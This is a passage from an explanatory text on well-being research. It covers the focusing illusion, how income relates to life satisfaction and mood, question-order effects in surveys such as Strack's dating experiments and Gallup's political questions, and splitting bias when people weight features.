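A stereotype is harder to rule out. Schkade and Kahneman thought that people had a stereotype of happy Californians, based on the climate. Someone who has absorbed this belief can repeat it without considering the weather. The importance ratings provide some evidence against this, since a student who believes that Californians are happy has no obvious reason to think that climate matters more to people elsewhere. A better test would compare places that differ visibly but have no reputation for making people happy. The dormitory study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert comes closer to such a test, and its participants made a similar mistake.

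Students in the two regions might also have judged their lives by different standards. A student in Ohio may compare her life with her friends' lives there, and a student in Los Angeles may do the same. Their lives could then differ in quality even though their ratings were equal, and the predictions might be right. The weather ratings count against this, because Midwestern students rated their winters about four points lower than Californians rated theirs, even though their neighbours had the same winters. But people may judge weather by a fixed standard and their lives by a local one.

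Students also gave their own lives higher ratings than they predicted for similar students elsewhere (an average of 2.79 compared with 1.99). Schkade and Kahneman suggested that this might be ordinary optimism about oneself. Such optimism would lower the predictions for both regions, so it does not explain why students expected more satisfaction in California.

Whether the predictions were wrong also depends on what the students were meant to predict. They predicted how people would rate their lives, and Schkade and Kahneman compared these predictions with actual ratings. Residents seem not to think about climate when they rate their lives, even after a mild prompt, but their days may still be more pleasant when the sun is out. Schkade and Kahneman thought the regions probably differed in hedonic experience (how pleasant life feels from moment to moment), but they did not measure it.

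### Knowing someone in the situation

A researcher can also ask people who know someone in the situation. In the paraplegia questionnaire, students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated far fewer bad moods than students who had never known a paraplegic. They also gave happier answers to most of the other questions, which asked how often paraplegics would show signs of happiness in particular situations.

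The two groups of students disagreed, but no paraplegics filled in the questionnaire, so it couldn't show which group was closer to the truth. Schkade and Kahneman relied on other research for that, including a 1982 study by Silver, which found that paraplegics' feelings were already mostly positive a few weeks after their accidents. This suggests that the friends and relatives were more accurate, though they may still have been too optimistic, since people often see their friends at the better times of the day.

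### Predicted moods and reported moods

Kahneman and colleagues compared predictions about various circumstances with reports from people living in them. They asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. They also asked women from this sample to predict how much of the time people in various circumstances typically spend in a bad mood. The table shows the published gaps, which differ slightly from those calculated from the other figures because of rounding.

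| Circumstances compared | Reported bad mood (%) | Predicted bad mood (%) | Reported gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income below $20,000 / above $100,000 | 32.0 / 19.8 | 57.7 / 25.7 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Woman over 40: alone / married | 21.4 / 23.1 | 41.1 / 27.9 | −1.7 | 13.2 |
| Supervision at work: close / not close | 36.5 / 19.1 | 64.3 / 22.3 | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| No health insurance / excellent benefits | 26.6 / 22.2 | 49.7 / 19.2 | 4.5 | 30.5 |

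In each comparison, the women expected a much larger gap than the reports showed. They expected older women on their own to have far more bad moods than married women, but the older women had slightly fewer. The income comparison uses reports from only 64 poorer and 59 richer women, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller than 12.2 points.

Most of the error was in predictions about people in worse circumstances. The women overestimated bad moods by 20 to 28 percentage points for people who were poor, alone, closely supervised or uninsured, but were within about 6 points for people in better circumstances. The focusing illusion should also make good circumstances look better than they are, but in three of the four comparisons it didn't. Kahneman and colleagues noted that the women overestimated bad moods in general, which might have hidden a tendency to exaggerate the benefits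 of money or marriage. The women may also have paid little attention to marriage or insurance because they considered them normal.

The predictions were also about how people *typically* feel, while the reports covered a single workday. One day is a poor measure of how one woman usually feels, but unusual days should largely cancel out in a group average. Weekends are a bigger problem, because the predictions may have included them. People asked about a typical poor person may also rely on a stereotype, while people asked about yesterday mostly rely on memory. The reports could also reflect different standards, if women who are used to hardship have to feel worse than others before they call a mood bad.

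Kahneman and colleagues included the women who were poor, single, closely supervised or uninsured in the group that made the predictions. The study therefore compares answers to two questions as much as it compares two groups of people. A woman on a low income can say how her day went yesterday, but when she estimates how poor people generally feel, she focuses on poverty, as anyone else does.

Kahneman and colleagues also had data from 745 women in Columbus, Ohio. Household income correlated at 0.32 with the women's life satisfaction, at 0.20 with their estimates of how much of the time they were in a good mood, and at only 0.06 with their happiness averaged over the episodes of a day. Being married, having a job and being more educated showed the same pattern. The weaker correlations with average happiness don't seem to come from a noisier measure, because when the researchers questioned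 229 women twice, two weeks apart, the happiness averages were about as stable as life satisfaction.

In another study, researchers asked 374 workers how they felt at roughly 25-minute intervals during a working day. Personal income had almost no correlation with happiness (0.01), and workers with higher family incomes reported slightly more anger and anxiety as well as more excitement. This is weak evidence about the benefits of money in general, because people do much of their spending and worrying about bills outside work.

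### Low incomes and high ones

Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being?*, tested people's beliefs about a wider range of incomes. They asked 429 Americans from an online panel to rate their own lives from 0 to 10, then to predict the rating of someone at each of ten household incomes. In a second study, 315 people used a scale from 0 to 100 to predict how they would rate their own lives at each income, and then how someone else would.

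People expected those on low incomes to be much less satisfied than they were, but their predictions for incomes of $90,000 and above were fairly accurate. The pattern was similar whether they were predicting their own satisfaction or someone else's, so prejudice about poor people cannot easily explain it.

Participants saw one income after another, with nothing else to distinguish the lives they were rating. This would draw anyone's attention to money, and might also suggest that the researchers expected answers to differ by income. The comparison with real lives is weakest at the lowest incomes, because only 22 people in the second study had household incomes below $15,000. Aknin and colleagues considered whether students and retired people, who may have other resources, had made their low-income group unusually happy. They thought this unlikely because people in the lowest two brackets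 were in their mid-thirties on average and varied in age about as much as the other groups.

Aknin and colleagues thought the overall exaggeration might reflect a belief that gaining income makes people happier, that losing it makes them less happy, or both. They cited evidence for the second possibility that losses affect people more than equal gains. A person with a mortgage who imagines living on $25,000 may picture losing the house, while someone who has lived on $25,000 for years may never have had a mortgage. The first person's prediction might then be accurate for their own fall in income but wrong for most people who already live on that amount.

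### Newer evidence on income and mood

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that life evaluations kept rising with income but emotional well-being levelled off at about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth used smartphone experience sampling to collect more than 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed Americans. Average feelings improved steadily with the logarithm of income, so a rise from $20,000 to $60,000 was associated with the same improvement as a rise from $60,000 to $180,000.

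Income correlated at 0.17 with life satisfaction and at 0.09 with momentary feelings. Killingsworth had designed the two scales to match, and he asked about income on a separate occasion so that the survey would not remind people of it when they rated their lives or feelings. Income was still more closely related to life evaluation than to mood, as in Columbus, but the correlation was only about twice as strong, compared with about five times as strong in the earlier data. Killingsworth's participants were employed volunteers, so they do not represent all Americans.

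Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed these data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) concluded that the 2010 survey's yes-or-no questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, because most people had already given the happiest possible answers. In Killingsworth's data, happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, at incomes above about $100,000. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above that income.

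The overall relationship between income and happiness was still weak. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was only about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Killingsworth and colleagues also noted that, in the 2010 survey, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

Other researchers have questioned even the plateau among unhappy people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the joint analysis assumed a threshold at $100,000 and allowed happiness to jump there. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence of levelling off. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, objected that comparing richer and poorer people at one time cannot show what more money would do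 for anyone. Someone among the least happy at one income might not be among the least happy at another.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth extended his comparison to millionaires and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, the wealthiest groups rated their life satisfaction at nearly 6 out of 7, compared with just above 4 among people on low incomes. This complicates Aknin and colleagues' finding that people accurately judge how satisfied those with high incomes are. Their participants expected satisfaction to level off near the top of the scale, but the sample included too few very rich people to check the prediction for $1 million. If satisfaction keeps rising, people may underestimate it among the very rich. The wealthiest groups in Killingsworth's study did not report their momentary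 feelings, so it doesn't show whether their days are happier too.

Experiments can separate the effect of money from the characteristics of people who have it. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen amounts of cash to people in the United States and asked experts and the public to predict the results. The results were unexpected, and the explanation that best fitted the data was that receiving some money, but not enough, drew people's attention to their unmet needs, which distressed them. A gift can therefore shift its recipient's attention, and someone who imagines only the extra money will miss that change.

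### What a small effect of income would show

A small effect of income on mood doesn't by itself show that people overweight income. To show a focusing illusion, a researcher also needs to know how large people think the effect is, in the same units. Killingsworth did not ask for predictions, so his study neither measures how far people exaggerate nor refutes the illusion. If the true income gap in the Texas study had been 24.4 percentage points, twice what the women reported, their prediction of 32.0 would still have been too high, though by less. Any upward revision of money's effect on mood reduces the size of the illusion in the same way.

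A small effect could also have several causes. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people adapt to higher incomes, that they compare themselves with others whose incomes may rise too, and that richer people do not spend more of their time on enjoyable activities. In American data, men with family incomes above $100,000 spent 20 percent of their waking time on passive leisure such as television, compared with 35 percent for men with incomes below $20,000. The richer men spent more time working and commuting, though the poorer group probably includes more men without jobs. Women in Columbus rated working and commuting as less happy and more stressful. Someone who imagines being rich may think of golf and overlook the extra hours at work.

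Money can affect people's feelings even when they are not thinking about it. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives could statistically account for 74 percent of the relationship between income and momentary feelings. A person who can afford to leave a bad job may feel better all day without thinking about her salary. If so, the time people spend thinking about money is a poor measure of how much it affects their feelings, and part of the large effect that outsiders imagine may be real.

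Even if income has little effect on mood, people may not be giving it too much weight when they evaluate their lives. Income may contribute to other things they value, such as security or their children's education. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that people do give income too much weight, because a question about life satisfaction may make them think about their standing relative to others. Income's stronger correlation with life satisfaction than with mood is compatible with either explanation.

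### What each kind of judge knows

People in a situation know what fills their days and how the situation affects them hour by hour, but they usually don't know how they would feel without it. A student in Ohio can report that she dislikes the winter, but she knows no better than anyone else how satisfied she would be in Los Angeles. Researchers can avoid asking her to guess by having students in each region rate their own lives and comparing the ratings. This works only if the two groups are otherwise similar and use the scale in the same way.

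People imagining a situation can consider two lives at once, and they often know how the lives differ. The students in the California study predicted satisfaction with the weather quite well. They knew less about how much the weather mattered to residents, and they were wrong about which region's students felt safer. Their answers are still useful for studying why people move, since people decide to move based on what they expect.

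Friends and relatives see more of a person's ordinary life than a stranger does, but they miss the hours the person spends alone. People who have lived in both situations can compare them, but only from memory, and the former colostomy patients' answers may reflect unreliable memory or a different experience. Even a good comparison doesn't settle whose answer should count when patients and the public disagree about how bad an illness is.

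## Ordering the questions

A survey can ask about one part of life before or after it asks about life as a whole. If people judge their lives by whatever comes to mind, asking about dating or marriage first should make them think of that topic more readily and give it more weight in their overall answer. Researchers can test this without knowing how much dating really matters by randomly varying the question order and comparing the answers.

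### Two experiments on dating

Strack, Martin and Schwarz reported the best-known tests of this kind in *The context paradox in attitude surveys* (1987) and published them a year later as *Priming and communication*. In each of two experiments, 180 students at the University of Illinois filled in a short questionnaire. The researchers asked about dating because earlier work had found that students' happiness with dating was closely related to their general happiness.

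In one experiment, students rated their happiness with life in general and with dating, both on a scale from 1 to 11. A third answered the general question first. Another third answered the dating question first, at the bottom of one page, with the general question at the top of the next. The rest also answered the dating question first, but an introduction presented the two questions together as being about two areas of life that may be important for well-being.

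In the other experiment, students wrote down how many times a month they went on a date, instead of rating how happy they were with their dating. This meant they couldn't tick the same point on two identical scales. The table shows how strongly the answers about dating correlated with general happiness.

| | General question first | Dating question first | Dating first, with joint introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
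| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Dates per month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Later papers print the correlation of −0.12 as 0.12 or −0.012. The 1987 working paper has −0.12, and only that value fits its significance test for the difference between this group and the group with the joint introduction. A correlation so close to zero could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that dating made students unhappy.

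The order had no significant effect on average happiness, presumably because thinking about dating made some students rate their lives higher and others lower, and the changes cancelled out. A researcher would have concluded that the order didn't matter if they looked only at averages, or that dating was central to students' happiness if they looked only at the correlations in the middle column.

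Each correlation comes from only about 60 students, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8 for the 0.66, and from about −0.1 to 0.4 for the 0.16. Increases this large would still be unlikely by chance. The evidence for the fall from 0.55 to 0.26 is weaker, because it reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Oddly, a topic chosen for its close connection with students' happiness had almost no correlation with it when the general question came first.

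### What people take the question to mean

Accessibility explains why the correlations rose when dating came first, but not why the joint introduction lowered them again. Students who read the introduction had thought about dating just as recently as the others. Strack and colleagues explained the difference using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Under these rules, a cooperative speaker tries to give the other person information that they want and don't yet have.

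In one of the working paper's examples, someone asks a man "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" He will probably take the second question to be about his children, since he has already talked about his wife. If the first question was about his work instead, "family" includes his wife. Likewise, a student who has just described her dating may take "life in general" to mean the rest of her life if she thinks both questions belong to the same conversation.

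The weighted average from the worked example shows how this affects the answers. Suppose two students each score 7 on nine aspects of life, but one scores 9 on dating and the other 5. The weights below are invented.

| Weight on dating | Student who scores 9 on dating | Student who scores 5 on dating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no earlier question about dating) | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 (dating is in focus) | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
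| 0 (dating is left out) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When dating is in focus, each student's answer moves towards their feelings about dating, which psychologists call *assimilation*. When the students leave dating out, their answers move away from those feelings, which is called *contrast*. The average stays at 7.0 in both cases because one student is as far above 7 on dating as the other is below it.

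In the dating experiments, the joint introduction removed most of the assimilation but didn't produce contrast in this sense, because the correlations were still slightly higher than among students who answered the general question first. Better evidence of contrast comes from a 1979 survey of married people by Schuman and Presser, which Strack and colleagues wanted to explain. When the question about general happiness came first, 52.4 percent of respondents said they were very happy. When it followed a question about their marriage, only 38.1 percent did, although roughly two-thirds called their marriage very happy. This drop would be expected if people left their happy marriages out when judging their general happiness.

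Another survey, by Turner, seemed to show the opposite. Married people reported more general happiness after a question about their marriage than after a question about their finances. But without a group that was asked neither question first, this comparison can't show whether thinking about marriage raised reported happiness or thinking about money lowered it.

Strack and colleagues also tested the conversational explanation on two questions with nearly the same meaning. They asked 40 students in Mannheim how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The answers correlated at 0.91 when the questions appeared without comment, and at 0.59 when an introduction presented happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being. Students who read the introduction apparently looked for a difference between the two. Each group had only 20 students, but the result is hard to explain by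 accessibility because both groups answered the same questions.

The conversational account makes a different prediction when several specific questions come before the general one. After describing work, health, marriage and money, a respondent is more likely to take a question about "life as a whole" as a request to sum up than as a question about whatever is left. A joint introduction should then encourage people to use their earlier answers, whereas after a single specific question it would discourage them.

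A researcher can predict the direction of an order effect from how many specific questions come first and whether they seem to belong with the general one. One unconnected question should lead to assimilation, while one connected question should lead to exclusion and perhaps contrast. Several connected questions should lead respondents to summarize the topics already named.

Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) tested these predictions with questions about relationships. In the part of their work that later researchers tried to replicate, 100 people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when the life question came first. The account predicts this assimilation when nothing links the two questions. With so few participants, the true difference could have been anywhere from very small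 to larger than the one they found.

Researchers often insert unrelated questions, or change the answer format, to stop one question from affecting the next. Strack and colleagues pointed out that these measures make questions seem less connected, so on this account they may reduce contrast without preventing assimilation.

### Replications and stable answers

Before these experiments, some researchers already doubted that order effects were common. The working paper cites a 1985 review in which Schuman and Kalton found them less often than one might expect and concluded that they occur only in very special circumstances.

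Schimmack and Oishi (2005) combined the available studies in a meta-analysis and also tried to reproduce the effect with 225 participants. Their replication failed. On his blog, the Replication Index, Schimmack argues that strong order effects appear in only a few studies, all by Schwarz and Strack, and that other researchers have found much weaker effects that are often not statistically reliable. However, if some questionnaires cause assimilation and others cause contrast, averaging them in a meta-analysis can give a small effect even where individual effects are large. For this to explain the inconsistent results, the differences between studies would have to follow the pattern that the conversational account predicts, and not just be noise.

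The largest direct test came from Many Labs 2, a collaboration that repeated published psychology experiments. It put the two questions from Schwarz, Strack and Mai to 7,460 people. The correlation between the answers was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when the general question did. The difference was statistically significant, but small and in the opposite direction to the original result.

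Unlike participants in the original study, those in Many Labs 2 usually completed other tasks before these questions, which might have given them other things to think about. The collaboration therefore separately analyzed the 470 people who answered these questions before any other task, and found a correlation of 0.41 in both orders. A sample of this size could have missed a modest effect, but was very unlikely to miss one as large as the difference between 0.32 and 0.67.

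Schwarz and Strack's theory allows two replies to the Many Labs 2 result. People in a relationship may think of it whenever they judge their lives, so asking about it adds nothing. Or participants who saw two similar questions in a row may have treated them as connected and left the relationship out of their general answer, which would produce the slight fall in the correlation that Many Labs 2 found. But both replies seem to apply equally well to the 1991 study, where the correlation more than doubled. Unless researchers say in advance which topics come to mind unprompted and which questions will seem connected, the theory can accommodate a rise, a fall or no change.

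Long interviews test this differently, because respondents talk about many parts of their lives between one life evaluation and the next. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used data from people who had rated their life satisfaction more than once, both within a single interview and over periods of up to four years. The topics discussed during the interview had only small effects on the final rating, and the question's position in the interview made little difference. Respondents may have remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would make the ratings look steadier than the judgements behind them, though this is less of a concern for the finding about the question's position.

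Schimmack also reports, on the Replication Index, that measures of life satisfaction taken a month apart correlate above 0.8. That is hard to reconcile with the correlations of about 0.40 that Schwarz and Strack cited as evidence of instability. Some of the gap may come from the measures, since averaging several questions usually gives steadier scores than asking one.

Stable answers don't prove that people have a stored judgement, since the same things may come to mind each time. *Life-satisfaction is a momentary judgment and a stable personality characteristic* (2002) gives memories of emotional experiences and academic performance as examples. In the priming studies that Robinson and Klein discuss, researchers change what people have in mind just before they answer. An effect in such studies shows that passing information can enter a judgement, but not that the judgement consists mostly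 of such information.

Order effects can also be small for political questions. *Question order effects* tested two questions, about solidarity with Germany and with Europe, on a German online panel and found that their order had only a minor effect on the answers. People took about 16 seconds to answer whichever question came first and 8 or 9 seconds to answer the second. They may have been quicker the second time because they reused some of their thinking from the first question, or simply because they already knew the format.

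### Political questions in the Gallup survey

The strongest evidence for an order effect on life evaluation comes from a survey that wasn't designed to test for one. From January 2008, the polling company Gallup telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day. Interviewers asked them to place themselves on an imaginary ladder, with rungs from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Because it was an election year, interviewers asked about voting, the president or the direction of the country immediately before the ladder question.

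The economist Angus Deaton used these data to see how the financial crisis had affected Americans. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, he reports that the results made little sense. Life evaluation seemed to have more than recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest single jump of the period came on 6 April 2009, when nothing happened that could explain it. An increase of that size would ordinarily require income per person to more than double.

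Gallup had changed its questionnaire that day. It had already noticed that scores moved whenever it altered the political questions, and from 6 January it had asked a random half of respondents no political questions. For the next three months, the half who answered political questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower on the ladder. Each half had roughly 45,000 people, so chance can't explain the gap.

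Deaton compared the effect of asking about politics first with the effect of losing a job. Three-quarters of the population would have had to become unemployed to lower average life evaluation by as much. People's lives were the same on average in both halves of the sample, so the difference must have come from the questionnaire. Thinking about politics for a few seconds had made it affect people's life evaluations more than it seems to matter in most people's lives.

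Inauguration day offers a small check on this explanation. It was the only day in the three months when neither half answered political questions, and the gap between their averages shrank to 0.15 of a rung.

Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's evaluation of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. This fits assimilation well, since the content of one answer carries over into the next. It also suggests why the average fell. Students presumably had about as many good feelings about dating as bad ones, but most Americans had a low opinion of politics. Deaton notes that only a quarter of them approved of Congress in 2009 and 2010.

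Gallup assigned the questions at random, but people who disapprove of the country's direction may be less satisfied with their lives whether or not they are asked about it, so the finding about disapproval is less secure than the overall gap. Deaton and Stone also found that the political questions changed comparisons between groups. The questions made the age pattern of well-being more favourable to older people, and could even raise the life evaluations of African Americans. A researcher studying age or race with these data might have mistaken these effects for real differences between groups.

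### The transition question

The jump on 6 April happened because Gallup had added a question between the political questions and the ladder for the half of the sample asked about politics. Interviewers now asked, "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The gap between the two halves fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. In August, Gallup also dropped the question about the direction of the country and kept only the one about President Obama. After that, Deaton could no longer distinguish the two halves.

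The World Happiness Report (2013) put the reduction from the transition question at more than 80 percent, but warned that such questions can create effects of their own. Someone who has just thought about their "personal life" may then judge life as a whole by their family and relationships.

Caution is also needed because only people who had answered political questions heard the transition question, which invited them to say that they were satisfied. It may have turned their attention away from politics, as Gallup intended. Or they may have kept thinking about politics, but with a cheerful thought added that happened to offset the effect. Either would bring the averages together. A researcher could test this by giving the transition question to some people who had heard nothing about politics. If their life evaluations rose, the question would be doing more than removing the effect of the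 political questions.

Some of the effect of the political questions lasted well beyond the ladder question. About 16 questions later, after a series mostly about health, people who had answered political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They were also 1.7 points more likely to report feeling stress the day before and 0.6 points more likely to report anger. Their reports of happiness, enjoyment and smiling, which came still later in the interview, didn't change significantly.

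The lasting effect mattered because Deaton needed to correct the data for 2008, when everyone had been asked political questions. He used answers from people in 2009 who were not asked political questions to estimate how standard-of-living answers predicted ladder scores. He then used that relationship to estimate the ladder scores people in 2008 would have given without the political questions. Those questions had also lowered the standard-of-living answers, so he measured this bias during the three months of the experiment and added it back. He and Gallup made a similar correction that also used demographic, political and regional information.

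The correction reversed one of the main results. In the original data, Americans' life evaluations were higher at the end of 2010 than at the start of 2008, but in the corrected data they still hadn't recovered. The correction depends on the assumption that the link between standard of living and life evaluation was the same in 2008 as in the following years, and Deaton acknowledged that no method could avoid assumptions altogether.

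### How both findings can be true

Many Labs 2 and the Gallup experiment were both large and randomly assigned people to versions, so neither result is easy to dismiss. Many Labs 2 looked for a change in a correlation, while the Gallup data showed a change in an average. The dating experiments show that one can change a lot without the other changing. But this difference can't fully explain why the results differ. If a relationship question had made people give their relationships much more weight, the correlation should have risen in Many Labs 2, and it didn't.

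The difference between the topics probably matters more. According to Schwarz and Strack, a question has little effect if its topic would have come to mind anyway. Most people who have a partner don't need to be reminded that they do, but few would think about whether they approve of the president without being asked.

The same point helps explain the long interviews, which mostly cover familiar matters such as work, health and family. Once respondents have discussed several of them, no single topic dominates. The Gallup interviewers, however, opened with politics and went straight to the ladder question.

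This explanation fits the dating experiments less well. If dating was as important to students as the researchers had reason to believe, it should have come to mind without a prompt, and the question order should have made little difference. Given the small samples and later failures to replicate, the original correlations more likely exaggerated the effect, although dating may also matter to students without coming to mind when they judge their whole lives.

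Other explanations of the Gallup result don't involve attention to politics. The questions might have put people in a bad mood, which affected their answers. The small increases in reported stress and anger give this some support. But Deaton found that average ladder scores hardly changed between weekdays and weekends, although people felt noticeably better at weekends. If ordinary mood changes affect the ladder so little, a moment of irritation probably doesn't account for most of a 0.6-rung drop. People might also have taken the ladder question partly as a question about life in the country. The transition question would have corrected that misunderstanding too, by making clear that the next question was about their own life.

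The order of questions can change how people rate their lives, but it often doesn't. An earlier question seems most likely to matter when it raises a subject that people wouldn't have thought of and comes immediately before the general question. If most respondents feel the same way about the subject, the earlier question will also shift the average rating. A few experiments on dating and marriage are not enough to show that every earlier question has a strong effect, but their failure to replicate doesn't justify ignoring question order.

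### Rules for ordering

The simplest protection is to ask for the life evaluation first, as Gallup did with half its sample. This matters most when researchers want to know how strongly some part of life is related to life as a whole, because an earlier question about that part can inflate or reduce the relationship. The general question might also affect the specific ones, but Turner's survey found no sign that order had a similar effect on people's ratings of their marriages. If a topic is especially likely to affect the life evaluation, researchers can ask about it on a different occasion, as Killingsworth did with income.

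If a specific question has to come first, researchers should decide whether the general question should include that topic, and tell respondents. Otherwise, someone who has just described their marriage can't know whether the interviewer wants to hear about it again. If there are several specific questions, they should cover the main parts of life, since people may treat the general question as a request to sum up the topics already mentioned.

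Putting unrelated questions in between does not reliably prevent order effects. The effect of politics on answers about living standards persisted through about 16 of them, and Deaton cites an experiment by Bishop in which an order effect lasted through as many as 101. A transition question can work much better, but it needs to be tested against a version in which nothing sensitive comes first. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) took this approach when they tried to replicate the political effect, recruiting 4,500 people online for their first study and examining ways to reduce the earlier question's influence. Such effects can differ between groups, so it is also worth checking whether a transition question works for people who approve and people who disapprove, and for older and younger respondents.

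Surveys that track well-being should keep the opening questions the same in every round. A constant bias makes the level wrong but may leave the trend usable, provided that people's feelings about the earlier topic don't change. Feelings about politics do change, so keeping political questions in the same place is a weaker safeguard than putting the ladder first. If the order has to change, researchers should run the old and new versions side by side on random halves of the sample for a while. Gallup did this only in 2009, and had to reconstruct the previous year from answers to other questions.

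Randomising the question order for each respondent can show whether order affects the answers, but it doesn't remove the effect from the combined results. If hearing political questions first lowers ratings on the ladder by 0.6 of a rung, and half the sample hears them first, the overall average is 0.3 of a rung too low. The answers from people who began with the general question are then the better estimate, even though using only those answers discards half the sample.

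## Wording the question and listing the features

A survey that first asks people to evaluate their lives can still direct their attention, because they usually learn its topic before the first question. The researcher also decides which features to list, how finely to divide them, and whether people answer by rating, choosing or filling in a number. Any of these decisions can change how much weight people give a feature, though not always by drawing attention to it.

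### Announcing the subject

The telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease that Loewenstein and Ubel described also varied its stated subject. Each of the 156 patients heard either that a medical center was surveying people with Parkinson's or that a university was surveying the general population. Interviewers asked everyone about satisfaction with life before satisfaction with health, so question order could not explain any difference between the groups.

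Health satisfaction and life satisfaction correlated at 0.34 after the general introduction and at 0.63 after the one about Parkinson's. Health satisfaction therefore accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in life satisfaction in the first group and 40 percent in the second (the squares of the correlations). If the groups were about the same size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.52 in the first and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the second. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

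In a second experiment, with 99 patients, interviewers asked about health first. The correlation was high whichever introduction patients had heard, as if asking about health first had the same effect as the Parkinson's introduction. Patients who heard that introduction also rated their lives lower, so the equal averages that Loewenstein and Ubel reported don't hold for every version of the survey.

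The researchers thought the introduction had brought patients' health to mind, but it also told patients who was calling and why. Someone whose medical center calls about Parkinson's may take "your life" to mean "your life with Parkinson's" and give a sensible answer to that narrower question. The experiments also can't show which correlation better reflects how much health matters in these patients' lives.

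Schkade and Kahneman tried something similar in the California study. They told half the students that the survey was about the well-being of students across the country, and the other half that it was about the effect of climate on well-being. Mentioning climate in the description did not change how important students said climate was.

If the prompt had made students give climate much more weight, it should have lowered life satisfaction in the Midwest, where students disliked the winters, relative to California. The study had roughly 275 students for each combination of region and introduction, so it could have missed a change of up to about 0.4 points in the gap between the regions. It would probably have detected a change of 0.6 points, the amount by which outsiders overestimated California's advantage.

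Schwarz and Strack's theory doesn't easily explain why the introduction mentioning Parkinson's had an effect and the one mentioning climate didn't. Climate is less likely than illness to come to mind unprompted, so mentioning it should have made more difference. Perhaps a topic also has to seem relevant once it comes to mind. A patient can readily see what Parkinson's has to do with being satisfied with life, but a student in Ohio may remember the snow and still not consider it when judging how satisfied they are.

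The Parkinson's introduction was also more personal, since it addressed people as patients, whereas everyone on a campus shares the weather. It came from a caller, while the students read theirs on a form. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell which difference mattered. Until someone varies them separately, a researcher who recruits people because of an illness should assume that announcing the illness may affect the answers.

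### Effects that last until the next survey

Researchers can ask about a sensitive topic on another day to keep it out of a life evaluation, but people may still have it in mind when the next survey arrives. In *‘Oops…I did it again’*, Dolan and Metcalfe (2010) studied 309 soccer fans around a major European match. They randomly assigned fans to rate their happiness either both before and after the match or only afterwards. Among fans of the losing team, those who had also answered beforehand rated their happiness after the match one point lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those asked only afterwards.

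The earlier survey may have made the match matter more to these fans, so that losing hurt more. Or it may have affected only their answers, by reminding them of the match when they took the second survey. Either way, researchers who follow the same people over time could mistake an effect of their first survey for an effect of the event.

Beja (2013), in *Focusing on the Focusing Illusion…*, found no such effect at Ateneo de Manila University in the Philippines. He surveyed 317 students two weeks before a basketball championship and again afterwards, and another 267 only afterwards. Students who had taken the first survey did not differ significantly from the others in how they later rated the championship's effect on their happiness, or in how happy they were with their lives.

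The studies don't directly contradict each other, because Ateneo won, and Dolan and Metcalfe found their effect among losers. Beja noted that students regarded the title as "in the bag", so the first survey may have given them little to worry about. He also waited two weeks after the victory to ask again. One experiment in each direction isn't enough to tell how often a first survey has this effect, but researchers can check for it by giving some participants only the later survey.

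### Dividing one feature into several

Many questionnaires ask people to weight a list of features. Decision analysts, who help organizations choose between options such as power plant sites, often arrange the list as a *value tree*. Its main branches are broad objectives, and its smaller branches are the attributes that make up each objective. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people trees with the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts that were spelled out in more detail.

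This is called *splitting bias*. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) offers one explanation, which is that people start by giving every item on the list the same weight, then adjust towards what they really think but stop too soon.

Suppose someone choosing a town to live in really gives health a weight of 0.2, and work and family 0.4 each, but when asked to weight a list, they start from equal weights and move only halfway to the true ones. With three items, they start at 0.33 each, so health gets 0.27. Now the researcher replaces "health" with "pain", "mobility" and "sleep". The list has five items, so the person starts at 0.2 each. If health's true weight is split evenly among the three new items, each has a true weight of 0.067 and gets 0.133. Together they get 0.4, compared with 0.27 when health was a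 single item.

| | True weight | Health listed as one item | Health listed as three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Work | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Family | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

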